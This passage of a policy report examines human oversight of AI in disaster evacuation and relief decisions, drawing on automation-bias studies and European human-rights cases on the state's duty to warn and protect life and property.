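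Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in 2025, has the advantage over the EU's list that it covers fixed-rule programs as well as machine learning and does not depend on a list of uses. A federal department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects are, then publishes the result. A human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where harm is hard or impossible to reverse, but the system can decide without a person at the two lower levels. The directive has no general exemption for emergencies, but it applies to federal departments, while provinces and municipalities run most evacuations.

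A Canadian department would have to classify a grant program carefully, because the level depends partly on how well appeals work. A wrong refusal that the department corrects within a week may be a low-level harm, but one that causes a family to lose its home is not.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is more general. Its parties must ensure that public authorities' AI is subject to oversight, that the authorities assess its risks, and that people can challenge decisions that significantly affect their human rights. It excludes national security and defence, but not disaster relief. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it when it opened in September 2024. Its duties will bind only those that ratify it, and only once five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have done so.

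### Following a robot away from the exit

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on evacuation advice. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, going straight there for some and first wandering into the wrong room for others. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although participants could have left by the door they had come in through.

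All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost minutes earlier. The researchers then tried to find out what would stop people from following it. In one small test, the robot pointed to a dark room whose doorway was partly blocked by furniture. Two of six participants tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the main entrance.

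The groups were small, the participants were evacuees rather than officials, and some may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. Still, the result is a problem for any plan that relies on people to catch a system's errors because they have seen it fail before.

Time pressure makes AI errors harder to catch. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which some of the AI's predictions were wrong. People disagreed with the wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues then gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with explanations, this improved accuracy, but it does not help people catch errors that the AI makes confidently.

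### Officials given algorithmic advice

The evidence on officials is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, people were no more willing to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks in Dutch childcare benefits had recently made them more alert to such bias.

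The civil servants could still have missed errors, because a person who defers equally to software and to a human expert will approve the software's mistakes. The experiment tested whether people give algorithms special trust, but an agency needs to know how many wrong recommendations staff approve.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of real decisions, is more encouraging. It examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family and had spoken to the callers. An official who reviews hundreds of relief refusals, each from a one-line summary, has neither advantage.

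Human oversight can fail even among professionals. In the 2025 study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Someone who sees one application at a time has little chance of noticing discrimination.

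The other trial, reported by Qazi and colleagues in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six medical cases with advice from GPT-4o. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had not been altered. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot, since reviewers who rarely find an error have less reason to keep looking. The trial also casts doubt on how much Article 14 can achieve by making overseers aware of automation bias.

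Disaster agencies have less evidence to draw on. The experiment by D'cruz and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compared AI with human operators who worked without its advice, so it cannot show whether a person checking the AI would have done better than either alone. In Lim's 52-person study, participants reported a lower mental workload with AI-written recommendations than with ordinary alerts (41.2 against 58.7 on a standard scale). Municipal staff also trusted the system more once it logged the source of each recommendation. Neither measure shows whether they would have noticed a wrong recommendation. Logs could even make automation bias worse if staff trust a recommendation because it comes with a record, but nobody reads that record.

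### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask. Green argues that the promise of oversight then makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the supplier can say the same.

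Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to show that using an algorithm for the decision was appropriate and that experiments supported its planned form of oversight. The public could then review the case before the agency adopted the system. For the Dutch placement tool, COA would have had to test whether staff could spot a bad recommendation before relying on their judgement as a safeguard.

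One reply to Green is that people do catch some errors, as in Allegheny County, so removing them would lose something. But Green is not proposing to remove them, only to stop agencies from relying on them without evidence. Another reply, from Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) in *Humans in the Loop*, is that people in a system can also explain decisions, treat applicants with dignity and keep things running when the software fails. For example, a caseworker who finds no errors may still be the only person who can tell Rosa which document to send.

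The AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone, because it also requires suppliers to test accuracy and manage risks. This is a fair defense of the Act for relief programs. It is weaker for evacuation software, which may not be on the Act's list of high-risk systems. A commander's approval would then be the main safeguard.

The most practical objection is that an agency has no time to hold a public review while a river is rising. It could hold the review in advance, though, since most disaster software is bought long before the disaster. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, warns that too many people treat a human reviewer as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI, though he does not oppose human oversight.

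### Twenty seconds or five minutes

How much a review achieves depends largely on how long it takes. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications for relief and 50 of the refusals are wrong. At invented catch rates, a 20-second look at each refusal would catch 10% of the errors, and a five-minute check would catch 60%. If the agency can identify the 300 doubtful refusals, which contain 40 of the 50 errors, it could give only those the five-minute check.

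| | Staff time | Errors found | Families still wrongly refused | Staff time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds for all 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 5 | 45 | 1.1 hours |
| 5 minutes for all 1,000 | 83 hours | 30 | 20 | 2.8 hours |
| 5 minutes for the 300 most doubtful | 25 hours | 24 | 26 | 1.0 hour |

The full check takes 78 more hours than the quick look and helps 25 more families, or about three hours per family. If the average grant is several thousand dollars, that is a good use of staff time. The quick look takes less staff time per error found, so a manager who judged the reviews by that figure would choose it, but 45 of the 50 families would still go without relief.

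Checking only the doubtful cases is better still, provided the program can identify them. Climate RADAR, Lim's system, does something similar, sending a recommendation to staff only when its confidence is low or a safety check fails. But nobody opens the other 700 refusals, ten of which are errors. If the program wrongly refuses people like Rosa with high confidence, their cases will never reach a reviewer. The agency should also check a random sample of those 700.

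Reviewers can also make errors. If the five-minute check wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct refusals, the agency makes 19 mistaken payments while it corrects 30 wrongful refusals. Most relief agencies should accept that trade-off.

An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by secretly adding test cases to their queue. If it adds 40 refusals it knows are wrong and reviewers reverse four, the catch rate is about 10%. The agency then knows that its human oversight is mostly a formality, and can give reviewers more time or find out what they are missing. The test cases must resemble real ones for the result to be useful.

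### When approval takes too long

In an earthquake, there may be no time for human approval. Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so it reaches a town 35 kilometres away in about 10 seconds. If sensors and software need 5 seconds to detect the earthquake, people have 5 seconds to take cover. An official who spent those 5 seconds looking at the data would leave them no time. ShakeAlert therefore sends its alerts without human approval. This risks false alerts, like the one in Nevada, but people who drop to the floor unnecessarily lose very little.

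A flood usually leaves minutes or hours to act, so an agency has to choose what happens when the duty officer does not respond. In that case, a "hold until approved" system sends nothing, while a "send unless stopped" system sends the order when the countdown ends. If the officer always responded in time, the two designs would differ only in how they influenced the officer's judgement.

The earlier example of the town and the care home can be used to compare them. At a 5% chance of a flood, staying meant 2.5 expected deaths in the town and 1.5 in the care home, while leaving meant 0.5 and 3. Suppose each place faces 100 such nights and the officer fails to respond on ten of them. The expected deaths on those ten nights would be:

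| | Hold until approved | Send unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 25 | 5 |
| Care home | 15 | 30 |

A single default for the whole county would be wrong for either the town or the care home, because only the town should receive its order automatically.

These figures assume that the 5% forecast is accurate. If some recommendations come from broken gauges, the real chance of a flood is lower. But the town's threshold is only 1%, so sending automatically remains the better default unless more than four in five recommendations come from broken gauges. If false alarms make people ignore later orders and this raises the threshold to 2%, the limit falls to three in five.

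A fault in the sending software is a different problem. One such fault sent the Kenneth Fire alert to nearly 10 million people. An automatic system therefore needs its own limits. Climate RADAR restricts how many people a message can reach and gives staff a set period to withdraw it. A city could also let the system automatically send warnings to get ready but require a person to approve orders to leave.

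An unanswered request could also go to a second officer after three minutes. If each officer misses one request in ten, both would miss one in a hundred. This assumes the two miss requests for unrelated reasons, which is unlikely on the night of a major storm.

Existing rules do not settle which design to use. Article 14 of the AI Act would allow either for a high-risk system if a person could monitor the system and intervene effectively. A countdown that regularly expires before anyone can read the recommendation would be hard to defend under that article. Canada's directive probably does not apply to evacuation orders, because it concerns decisions about individual clients, not instructions to everyone in an area. If it did apply, it would rule out "send unless stopped", because it requires a human to make the final decision where harm is irreversible.

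### The official who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that in a complex system, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the people who built it.

An alert that involved no AI illustrates the risk. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and alerted the state's residents that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Federal investigators found that the software and procedures had allowed one person to send the alert without a colleague's confirmation, and that the agency had no plan for correcting a false alert. The state fired the employee,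 and the head of the agency resigned. The agency then required two people to send an alert.

Fear of blame can also distort decisions. An officer who wrongly rejects a recommendation will have to explain why, while one who wrongly accepts a recommendation can say that the software advised it. Recording reasons only for rejections, as COA does with refugee placements, adds to this pressure. It would be fairer to also record reasons for a random sample of acceptances. The incentive can reverse when the software recommends an evacuation, because the public may blame the officer who approves a false alarm.

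Officials may also see a fault and be unable to fix it. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in the use of AI in British public services, mainly in support for children with special educational needs. One said councils were "at the mercy of vendors", because suppliers did not always act promptly on requests for changes. Interviewees also identified gaps in human accountability. If a duty officer has reported a faulty flood gauge three times and the supplier has not repaired the software, the officer's approval is little evidence of who caused the next missed alarm.

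Agencies can reduce the risk by recording the circumstances of each approval as well as the officer's name. The record should show what was on the screen, how long the officer had, how many other cases were waiting and which warnings about the system managers had already received. It should also identify who chose the threshold, the staffing level and the default. Otherwise, investigators may have little more than the officer's name and the time of approval.

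## The right to life: when a state must warn and evacuate

In Europe, a family bereaved by a missed alarm would base a human rights complaint on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and binds 46 states. Since 1998, the European Court of Human Rights has held that Article 2 places a positive obligation on states to protect life, as well as a ban on killing.

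No court appears to have applied this obligation to an AI forecast. The main Strasbourg cases on disasters concern a rubbish tip, a mountain town and a reservoir. In all of them, officials had received written warnings.

### What officials knew

From the early 1970s, several Istanbul districts dumped household waste on a hillside in Ümraniye, and people built unauthorised homes near it. In May 1991 court-appointed experts reported that the tip had nothing to prevent a methane explosion and that the nearest homes were 50 metres away. The councils received the report that month. Istanbul City Council applied to have it set aside, and in 1992 opposed the local mayor's request to close the tip temporarily. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and the waste buried about ten homes, killing 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

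In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the government's argument that Öneryıldız had knowingly broken the law by living beside a rubbish tip, because the authorities had left his family undisturbed for five years, taxed them and charged them for public services. The court also found that the city could have installed a gas-extraction system without excessive cost, and that telling residents about the danger would not have been enough.

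Tyrnauz, a Russian town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, has mudslides almost every year. In August 1999 a mudslide badly damaged the dam that protected the town. The Mountain Institute, the state agency that monitored the hazard, asked the regional government for repairs and an early warning system. In January 2000 the institute wrote that repairs looked unfeasible and that the only way to avoid casualties was to put observers in the mountains. The head of the district warned of "record losses" in March, and the institute asked for observers again in July, but nobody sent them.

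At about 11 p.m. on 18 July 2000, mud flowed into the town. Police drove around with loudspeakers only after it had arrived. By morning the mud level had dropped and the gas and electricity were back on, so families went home. They saw no barriers or signs telling them not to. At 1 p.m. a stronger mudslide destroyed the dam and part of a nine-storey block of flats. Vladimir Budayev died while helping his wife's parents escape. He was one of eight people officially reported dead.

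The Russian courts held that nobody could have predicted a flow four times what the dam was designed for. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights replied that the dam was in such poor condition that a mudslide of any size could have been devastating.

The case closest to a forecasting dispute comes from Vladivostok. On 6 August 2001 meteorologists forecast 15 to 49 millimetres of rain in 12 hours for the next day. At least 236 millimetres fell, nearly five times the top of that range. To save the dam at the Pionerskoye reservoir, the water company increased the release of water from 12 to 167 cubic metres a second, and the water downstream was chest-deep within about 15 minutes.

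In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), Russia argued before the European Court of Human Rights that it could not have foreseen such heavy rain. The court accepted that the release of water from the reservoir was unavoidable. But officials had known since at least 1999 that heavy rain might force a release, and that rubbish and trees were blocking the river channel below. That year the city's emergency commission told them to clear the channel and restore the alarm system. They removed 30 old cars, but in July 2001 inspectors found the channel overgrown and full of car bodies again. The reservoir still had no working alarm.

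None of the applicants in the Vladivostok case had died or lost a relative in the flood. The court accepted the Article 2 complaints of the three who were at home at the time, because the water had put their lives at risk, and rejected those of the three who were out.

### The test

The cases apply roughly the same four steps:

1. **A real and immediate risk to life.** For natural hazards, the court asks whether the danger was imminent and clearly identifiable. The duty is strongest where a hazard keeps returning to a place where people live, as in Tyrnauz.
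2. **Knowledge.** The authorities must have known of the risk, or "ought to have known". In *Öneryıldız* the judges thought it impossible that the departments running the tip were unaware of the methane risk, since specific regulations covered it. Knowledge in one office can be enough. Tyrnauz's district officials said that no warning had reached them, but the regional government had several.
3. **Reasonable measures.** The authorities must do what is within their powers, but the court will not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on them.
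4. **Latitude over the means.** A state can choose how to protect people, and has more freedom with the weather than with dangers it creates. It still has to do something. When the court asked Russia what else it had done to protect Tyrnauz, the government could point only to the neglected dam and mud channel.

The failure must also have contributed to the death. In *Budayeva* the judges found this link for the death but not for the flats, since a warning lets people leave but does not protect buildings. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), a domestic violence case, the court asked only whether the missing measure had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome, which is easier to prove than the usual civil standard. If an evacuation order would have given the drowned man in the earlier flood example a 30% chance of survival, his widow would probably lose an ordinary civil claim in a common law country,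 but she might win in Strasbourg if the court applied *Opuz* to a disaster.

### When a forecast counts as knowledge

In that example, the river authority's software estimated a 30% chance of a flood, and nobody issued an evacuation order because the threshold was 40%. By analogy with Tyrnauz, the state knew of the risk even if the duty officer never opened the screen. The software's recommendation not to act would not change that. The government would have to defend the 40% threshold as a reasonable measure, which would be difficult if moving the town would cause few deaths.

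The Strasbourg court has not said how probable a danger must be to count as real. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care* (2012), Britain's Supreme Court considered the case of a suicidal patient whom a hospital had allowed to go home for the weekend. Experts put her risk of suicide at about 5% when she left, rising to about 20% over the next two days, and the judges held that this was a real risk under Article 2. A 5% chance of a deadly flood should therefore count too, but it is unclear whether a 1% chance would.

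A real risk does not always call for an evacuation. In the earlier example, the town and its care home both faced a 5% chance of flooding, but moving the care home's frail residents would have killed more people than it saved. The reasonable measure for the town is an evacuation order, while for the care home it may be to carry residents upstairs and send extra staff. Doing nothing for the care home would be hard to defend.

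In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about illegal waste dumping near Naples, the Strasbourg court held that the state had a duty to protect people even though the precise health effects were scientifically uncertain. The ruling supports acting on probabilities, even if a government objects that a forecast is too uncertain to count as knowledge. But pollution over decades leaves far more time to act than a flood.

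Hindsight is a more serious objection. Suppose a model gives each of 50 towns a 0.5% chance of flooding on each of 40 nights a year. That is 2,000 warnings and about ten floods. After each flood, bereaved families could find a warning in the archive, even though no flood followed the other 1,990. A fair court would ask what the authority should have done on all 2,000 nights. If each town's threshold is 1%, as in the earlier example, evacuating every time would kill more people than it saved. Keeping a second officer on duty and telling people to be ready would require little.

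Forecasts that the state neither made nor bought are harder to classify. Google publishes free river flood forecasts, and universities run experimental models. The argument that officials ought to have known is strong if a forecast has a good record on that river and neighbouring authorities already use it, but weak if the model is untested and nobody told the officials about it. If someone emails an alarming forecast to the duty officer, the officer should at least check it against the river gauges.

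If a government's knowledge of a danger depends on forecasts, it could be tempted not to make any. *Budayeva* counters this temptation because the judges treated the authorities' ignorance as part of the violation. Without observers in the mountains, the authorities could not estimate when a mudslide would come or how strong it would be.

### Must a state buy a better system?

In most cases, the right to life probably does not require a state to use AI to warn and evacuate people. Tyrnauz lacked people watching a river, not advanced technology. A town whose wardens and sirens reliably get everyone out can do without AI, because a state may meet its duty by other means.

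The argument for requiring a better system is strongest when the existing method keeps failing, officials have been told so, and a tested replacement is affordable. In *Öneryıldız* the judges relied partly on the fact that Turkish rules required gas extraction and that it was general practice. If AI flood forecasts became general practice, a government would find it harder to justify relying on an older method. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea accepted a similar idea in environmental law in 2011, when it advised that precautions against harm from seabed mining may become inadequate as scientific knowledge and technology improve.

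A state can also breach its duty to protect life by adopting a new system. If a government dismisses the people who read its river gauges and relies on a model that nobody has tested on extreme floods, it has chosen to weaken its protection. It would also risk a breach by ignoring its own plans, since the judges in *Kolyadenko* found that carrying out what officials had already decided was no great burden.

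The state's latitude may depend on what the software controls. The court treats running a reservoir as a dangerous activity, like running a rubbish tip, so the stricter standard would probably apply to software that decides when to release water. The looser standard for natural hazards would usually apply to software that only predicts rain.

### Investigating the deaths

If people die and the state may be responsible, Article 2 also requires the authorities to investigate without waiting for a complaint. The investigation must be prompt, independent and able to establish what happened, what was wrong with the safety system and which officials were involved.

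For unintentional deaths, a civil claim or disciplinary proceedings can be enough to satisfy Article 2. But if officials fully understood the likely consequences and still failed to use their powers, the lack of any prosecution may violate Article 2, even if the family can claim compensation. The court developed this rule for dangerous activities and extended the same principles to disaster relief in *Budayeva*.

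The experience of Khalimat Budayeva, the widow in that case, shows why a civil claim may not be enough. Prosecutors closed their case within about two weeks of her husband's death, having established only that a collapsing building had killed him. When she sued, she had to prove how much of the harm went beyond what the mudslide would have caused anyway. Only the authorities had the information she needed to prove this, and the Russian courts refused to call witnesses or appoint an expert.

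A prompt investigation can also fail. In the Istanbul case, two mayors received suspended fines of about €9.70 each for neglecting their duties, and the criminal court did not decide whether they were responsible for the deaths. In Vladivostok, investigators found that the blocked channel was the main cause of the flood, but the next criminal case was about building permits, and they closed that too.

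Victims' families do not have a right to a conviction. In *Murillo Saldias and Others v. Spain* (2006), about a deadly flood at an official campsite, the Strasbourg court accepted compensation awarded by an administrative court as a sufficient remedy after a thorough criminal investigation led to no convictions.

If the river authority's software kept no record, investigators could not find out what the duty officer saw. There is a strong argument that this breaches the duty to investigate, because the state chose a system that made the investigation impossible. In *Budayeva*, Russia gave no reason for failing to send observers, and the judges concluded that it had no justification. A missing log could count against the state in the same way. The state would have a better defence if the flood had destroyed the server, or if phone records and messages showed what the officer knew.

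A model that nobody can explain is less of an obstacle, because investigators do not need to understand every calculation behind the 30% estimate. They could replace the frozen gauge reading with the true river level and run the model again. If the estimate rises to 80%, the gauge caused the missed alarm. But they need the original data and the same version of the model, and a supplier that updates its software every week may not have kept either. Rerunning is less useful for a language model that can give different advice each time. Running it 1,000 times would show how often it gives bad advice, but not what advice the officer received that night.

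The Vladivostok inquiries lasted almost three years, so agencies should keep logs for much longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum. Their contracts should also give investigators access to the system, since a supplier's trade secrets would be a weak excuse for not finding out why people died.

### Outside Europe

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the right to life in more than 170 countries, including the United States. In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this right to mean that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and can violate it even if nobody dies. Where necessary, states should also have disaster management plans for events such as hurricanes, tsunamis and earthquakes. The comment is authoritative but not binding, and it discusses autonomous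 weapons but not forecasting software. The United States does not let individuals complain to the committee, so the families of people who died in the Eaton fire have to rely on American courts.

Two international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change in 2025. Such opinions do not decide disputes, but national courts and governments often follow them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) announced its opinion on 3 July and, according to ASIL Insights (2025), called for "enhanced due diligence", a higher standard of care than usual. The Center for Gender and Refugee Studies (2025) reports that states must also develop laws and programmes for people displaced by climate change. An enhanced standard of care would make it harder to justify ignoring a tested flood forecast, though that goes beyond what these accounts report.

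The International Court of Justice's opinion of 23 July, published in the United Nations' *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), devotes a single paragraph to displacement, according to Columbia Law School. Under that paragraph, states must not return people to a place where there is a real risk of irreparable harm to their right to life, including harm caused by climate change. This protects people who have crossed a border, not those evacuated within their own country. UNSW's *How the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change addresses displacement* (2025) welcomes the paragraph but would have liked more detail. The opinion bears on early warning mainly through the Paris Agreement, which lists warning systems among the ways in which states should cooperate to adapt. The court held that states must carry out their adaptation duties with due diligence.

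A treaty on disasters could be more specific. The International Law Commission completed a draft in 2016, and the General Assembly decided in 2024 to turn it into a treaty, according to the Platform on Disaster Displacement's *Treaty on the Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* (2026). The draft would require states to reduce the risk of disasters, including by installing and operating early warning systems. UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, says that a binding text would clarify what states have to do. A state with no warning system would then be easier to hold to account, but the draft sets no standard for how good the system must be.

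States discussed the draft treaty in April 2026 and are due to negotiate it in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary, according to the United Nations. The draft mentions displacement only in its definition of a disaster, and some governments want to remove even that, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific needs disaster displacement included in treaty* (2026). Disasters caused almost 70% of the 65.8 million internal displacements recorded in 2024.

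### People whom a warning does not reach

Raisa Kolyadenko, one of the residents in the Vladivostok case, is disabled. Her daughter and granddaughter ran to her flat and helped her onto the roof as the water inside rose to her waist. The judges found that the state had failed to protect her life, but they did not examine the rescue operation or consider whether she needed extra help.

Other rules suggest that the state owed her more. Article 14 of the European Convention forbids discrimination in the protection of its rights. In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the court held that a state can discriminate by treating people the same when their situations are significantly different. Article 11 of the UN disability convention requires states to take all necessary measures to protect people with disabilities in natural disasters. No court appears to have applied these rules to AI warnings.

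Suppose a flood is five hours away. Most households can leave in two hours, but people who need a wheelchair-accessible van need six, because the few vans must make several trips. An order sent now would give most of the town enough time but would come an hour too late for them. A system with a single threshold for everyone would repeat that mistake in every such flood. An earlier stage for people who need more time, like Japan's Level 3, is one way to avoid it. The danger is real. In July 2021, a flood drowned 12 residents of a home for people with disabilities in Sinzig, Germany.

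Officials also know that some people will not get a phone alert, so the authority can hardly claim ignorance. If 10% of a town's 6,000 residents have no suitable phone, 600 people, many of them old, will need a siren, a loudspeaker van or a knock on the door. The authority may not know which doors to knock on unless it keeps a register.

Software can now translate an alert in seconds, which leaves agencies less excuse for sending it only in the official language. The translation has to keep the difference between "leave now" and "be ready to leave", so agencies should have people check standard messages in advance. They also need a backup for the software. In April 2025 the US National Weather Service stopped translating its warnings for several weeks because its contract with an AI translation company had lapsed.

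The closest decided case was decided under American disability law, not a human rights treaty. In 2013 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, held that New York City's emergency plans discriminated against people with disabilities, partly because the city had not planned adequately for evacuating them from tall buildings. The case did not involve software, but the same reasoning could apply to an evacuation model built on the assumption that everyone can use the stairs.

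If only one bus is available, rescue software that maximises the number of people moved per hour will send it to a block of flats where 40 people can board in ten minutes before a home where 12 residents need an hour to board. That may be the right choice on the night, but it would be harder to defend if the city had refused for years to pay for accessible vans. Russia, similarly, could not excuse the damaged dam in Tyrnauz when nobody had funded the repairs.

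## Home, property and the right to return

Many people displaced by disasters later disagree with the government about a house, a piece of land or whether they can go back. Software can affect all three by marking land as unsafe, estimating what a house was worth and checking who owned it. No international court appears to have ruled on such software, so how the rules below apply to it is open to argument.

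### Property and home in the treaties

Three regional treaties protect property. Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state take possessions only in the public interest and on conditions set by law. Article 21 of the American Convention on Human Rights also requires just compensation. Article 14 of the African Charter lets a state encroach on property only in accordance with the law and for a public need or the general interest of the community. Switzerland has not ratified the European protocol, and the United States has not ratified the American Convention, although its constitution requires compensation when the government takes property.

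The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds far more countries but contains no right to property, because its drafters could not agree on when a state must pay compensation. A family outside the regional systems therefore cannot complain to the UN Human Rights Committee simply because the state took its land, but it may have a claim if the state discriminated. In *Simunek v. Czech Republic* (1995), the committee found a violation where a law returned confiscated property only to citizens living in the country.

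The right to a home gives some protection to people who own nothing. Article 17 of the Covenant forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with the home. Under Article 8 of the European Convention, a home is the place where someone actually lives and has lasting ties, whether or not they have a legal right to be there. In *Winterstein v. France* (2013), the Strasbourg court ruled for families who had lived for years on land in breach of planning rules, because the French courts had not considered whether evicting them was proportionate. A tenant whom a city wants to move out of a flood zone can use the same argument, but winning would not entitle the tenant to the value of the building.

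### When a government can move people for good

An evacuation order usually takes people away for days or weeks. Permanent resettlement needs stronger reasons, and two texts set out most of them. Many people regard the UN's *Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement* (Deng, 1998) as customary international law, according to Forced Migration Review, though they are not a treaty. The Kampala Convention (African Union, 2009) took effect in December 2012 and binds the African states that have ratified it. These texts and the European cases suggest seven questions about any plan to clear unsafe land.

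| Question | What the rules require | How a plan that relies on software could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An authority with the legal power takes a specific decision (Principle 7) | A city cuts off the water to every house in the red part of a map, and nobody ever decides to move the residents |
| Genuine aim | The safety and health of the residents require them to leave (Principle 6, Kampala Article 4) | The city sells the cleared land to a hotel company |
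| Proportion | A fair balance between the public interest and the burden on each person (European Court) | The city clears a whole street because two houses are at risk |
| Alternatives | The authority first explores every feasible way to avoid moving people (Principle 7) | Nobody works out what raising the houses would cost |
| Consultation | Residents get full information, and the authority seeks their free and informed consent (Principle 7) | Residents see the colours on the map but not the flood depths behind them |
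| Compensation | People recover their property or get just reparation (Principle 29, Kampala Article 12) | The valuation leaves out an extension that the family built |
| Return | Displacement lasts no longer than the circumstances require (Principle 6) | The city builds a levee and nobody runs the flood model again |

The guarantees on consent, information and court review in Principle 7 do not apply during the emergency stage of a disaster. Officials can therefore evacuate a street without residents' consent, but they cannot keep it empty for years under the same order. The Principles do not define when the emergency stage ends. One sensible sign is that officials have started planning for future floods instead of responding to the current one.

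The Kampala Convention goes further than the Guiding Principles on liability. Under Article 12, a state must make reparation to displaced people if it "refrains from protecting and assisting" them in a natural disaster, and Article 4 requires early warning systems in areas where displacement is likely. The Convention is weaker on development projects. Forced Migration Review notes that states must prevent displacement by projects only "as much as possible", whereas the Guiding Principles require compelling and overriding public interests to justify it. A government could exploit this difference by presenting the clearance of a poor riverside district as a flood-defence project. Communities with a special attachment to their land, such as herders, keep the stronger protection.

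### Ten years away from Boydaş

The main European case on displacement and property arose from an armed conflict, not a disaster. Fifteen people left Boydaş, a village in south-eastern Turkey, in 1994. They blamed the security forces, while the government blamed fighting with the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. In *Doğan and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights could not establish who was right because there had been no independent investigation. It therefore considered only the authorities' refusal to let the villagers back, which lasted until July 2003.

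Nine of the fifteen applicants had no title deeds, and Turkey argued that they had no property to lose. The court found that they had lived in their fathers' houses or built their own on family land, grazed animals on the common pasture and cut timber. It held that these resources, and the income from them, counted as possessions even without registered title.

The court accepted that security could justify closing the village but found the closure disproportionate, because the villagers had spent almost ten years in extreme poverty without compensation, other housing or enough money to live on. The judges relied on the Guiding Principles, under which a state must create the conditions for people to return voluntarily and safely, or to resettle elsewhere. They also found that refusing to let the villagers return had violated their right to their homes. About 1,500 similar cases were waiting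 in Strasbourg, according to the Council of Europe's *Doğan and Others v. Turkey*, and Turkey introduced new compensation rules.

This ruling matters for disasters because the villagers won without proving that the original evacuation was unlawful. By analogy, a city that rightly evacuates a street before a landslide may still owe its residents housing or money if it keeps them out for years. Repeated warnings from a slope model would help show that the danger was real, but would not excuse leaving residents without support.

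The right to go back to one's own house is fairly new. Forced Migration Review explains that the older "right of return" in human rights law covered only return to one's country. Principles 28 and 29, which are not binding, extend this right to homes and belongings. In 2005 a UN body approved the Pinheiro Principles, which are also non-binding and deal specifically with returning housing and land to displaced people.

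### Why the Tyrnauz flats counted for less

In *Budayeva*, the mudslide case described earlier, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life but not the right to property. The Court reasoned that a state must do everything within its power to protect lives from natural hazards, but only what is reasonable to protect possessions. The mudslide was exceptionally strong, and it was unclear how much of the damage a sound dam would have prevented.

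Russia also did not have to pay the market value of the flats. Residents had received free replacement housing and 13,200 roubles (about €530) for their belongings, without having to prove what they had lost. The judges thought that after a large disaster, quick and equal payments to everyone could be better than thousands of lawsuits.

Part of this reasoning is hard to accept, because Russia's failure to investigate, which the same judgment condemned, was one reason it was unclear how much damage a sound dam would have prevented. Simulations could now reduce this uncertainty. If a mudslide destroyed 60 flats and a simulation with the dam intact showed 20 destroyed, the neglect would account for about 40. A court might then find the causal link that was missing in *Budayeva*, though a state could question how well the model represents such an unusual event.

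Owners have a stronger claim when people created or controlled the hazard. In *Öneryıldız*, the rubbish tip case, the court found that Turkey had violated the rights to life and property, because the measures that would have saved the family would also have saved the house. In *Kolyadenko*, where a reservoir flooded homes in Vladivostok, it found violations of the rights to home and property. An owner would probably have a stronger claim against a state whose software opened a dam's gates at the wrong time than against one whose software failed to predict rain.

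### Hazard maps

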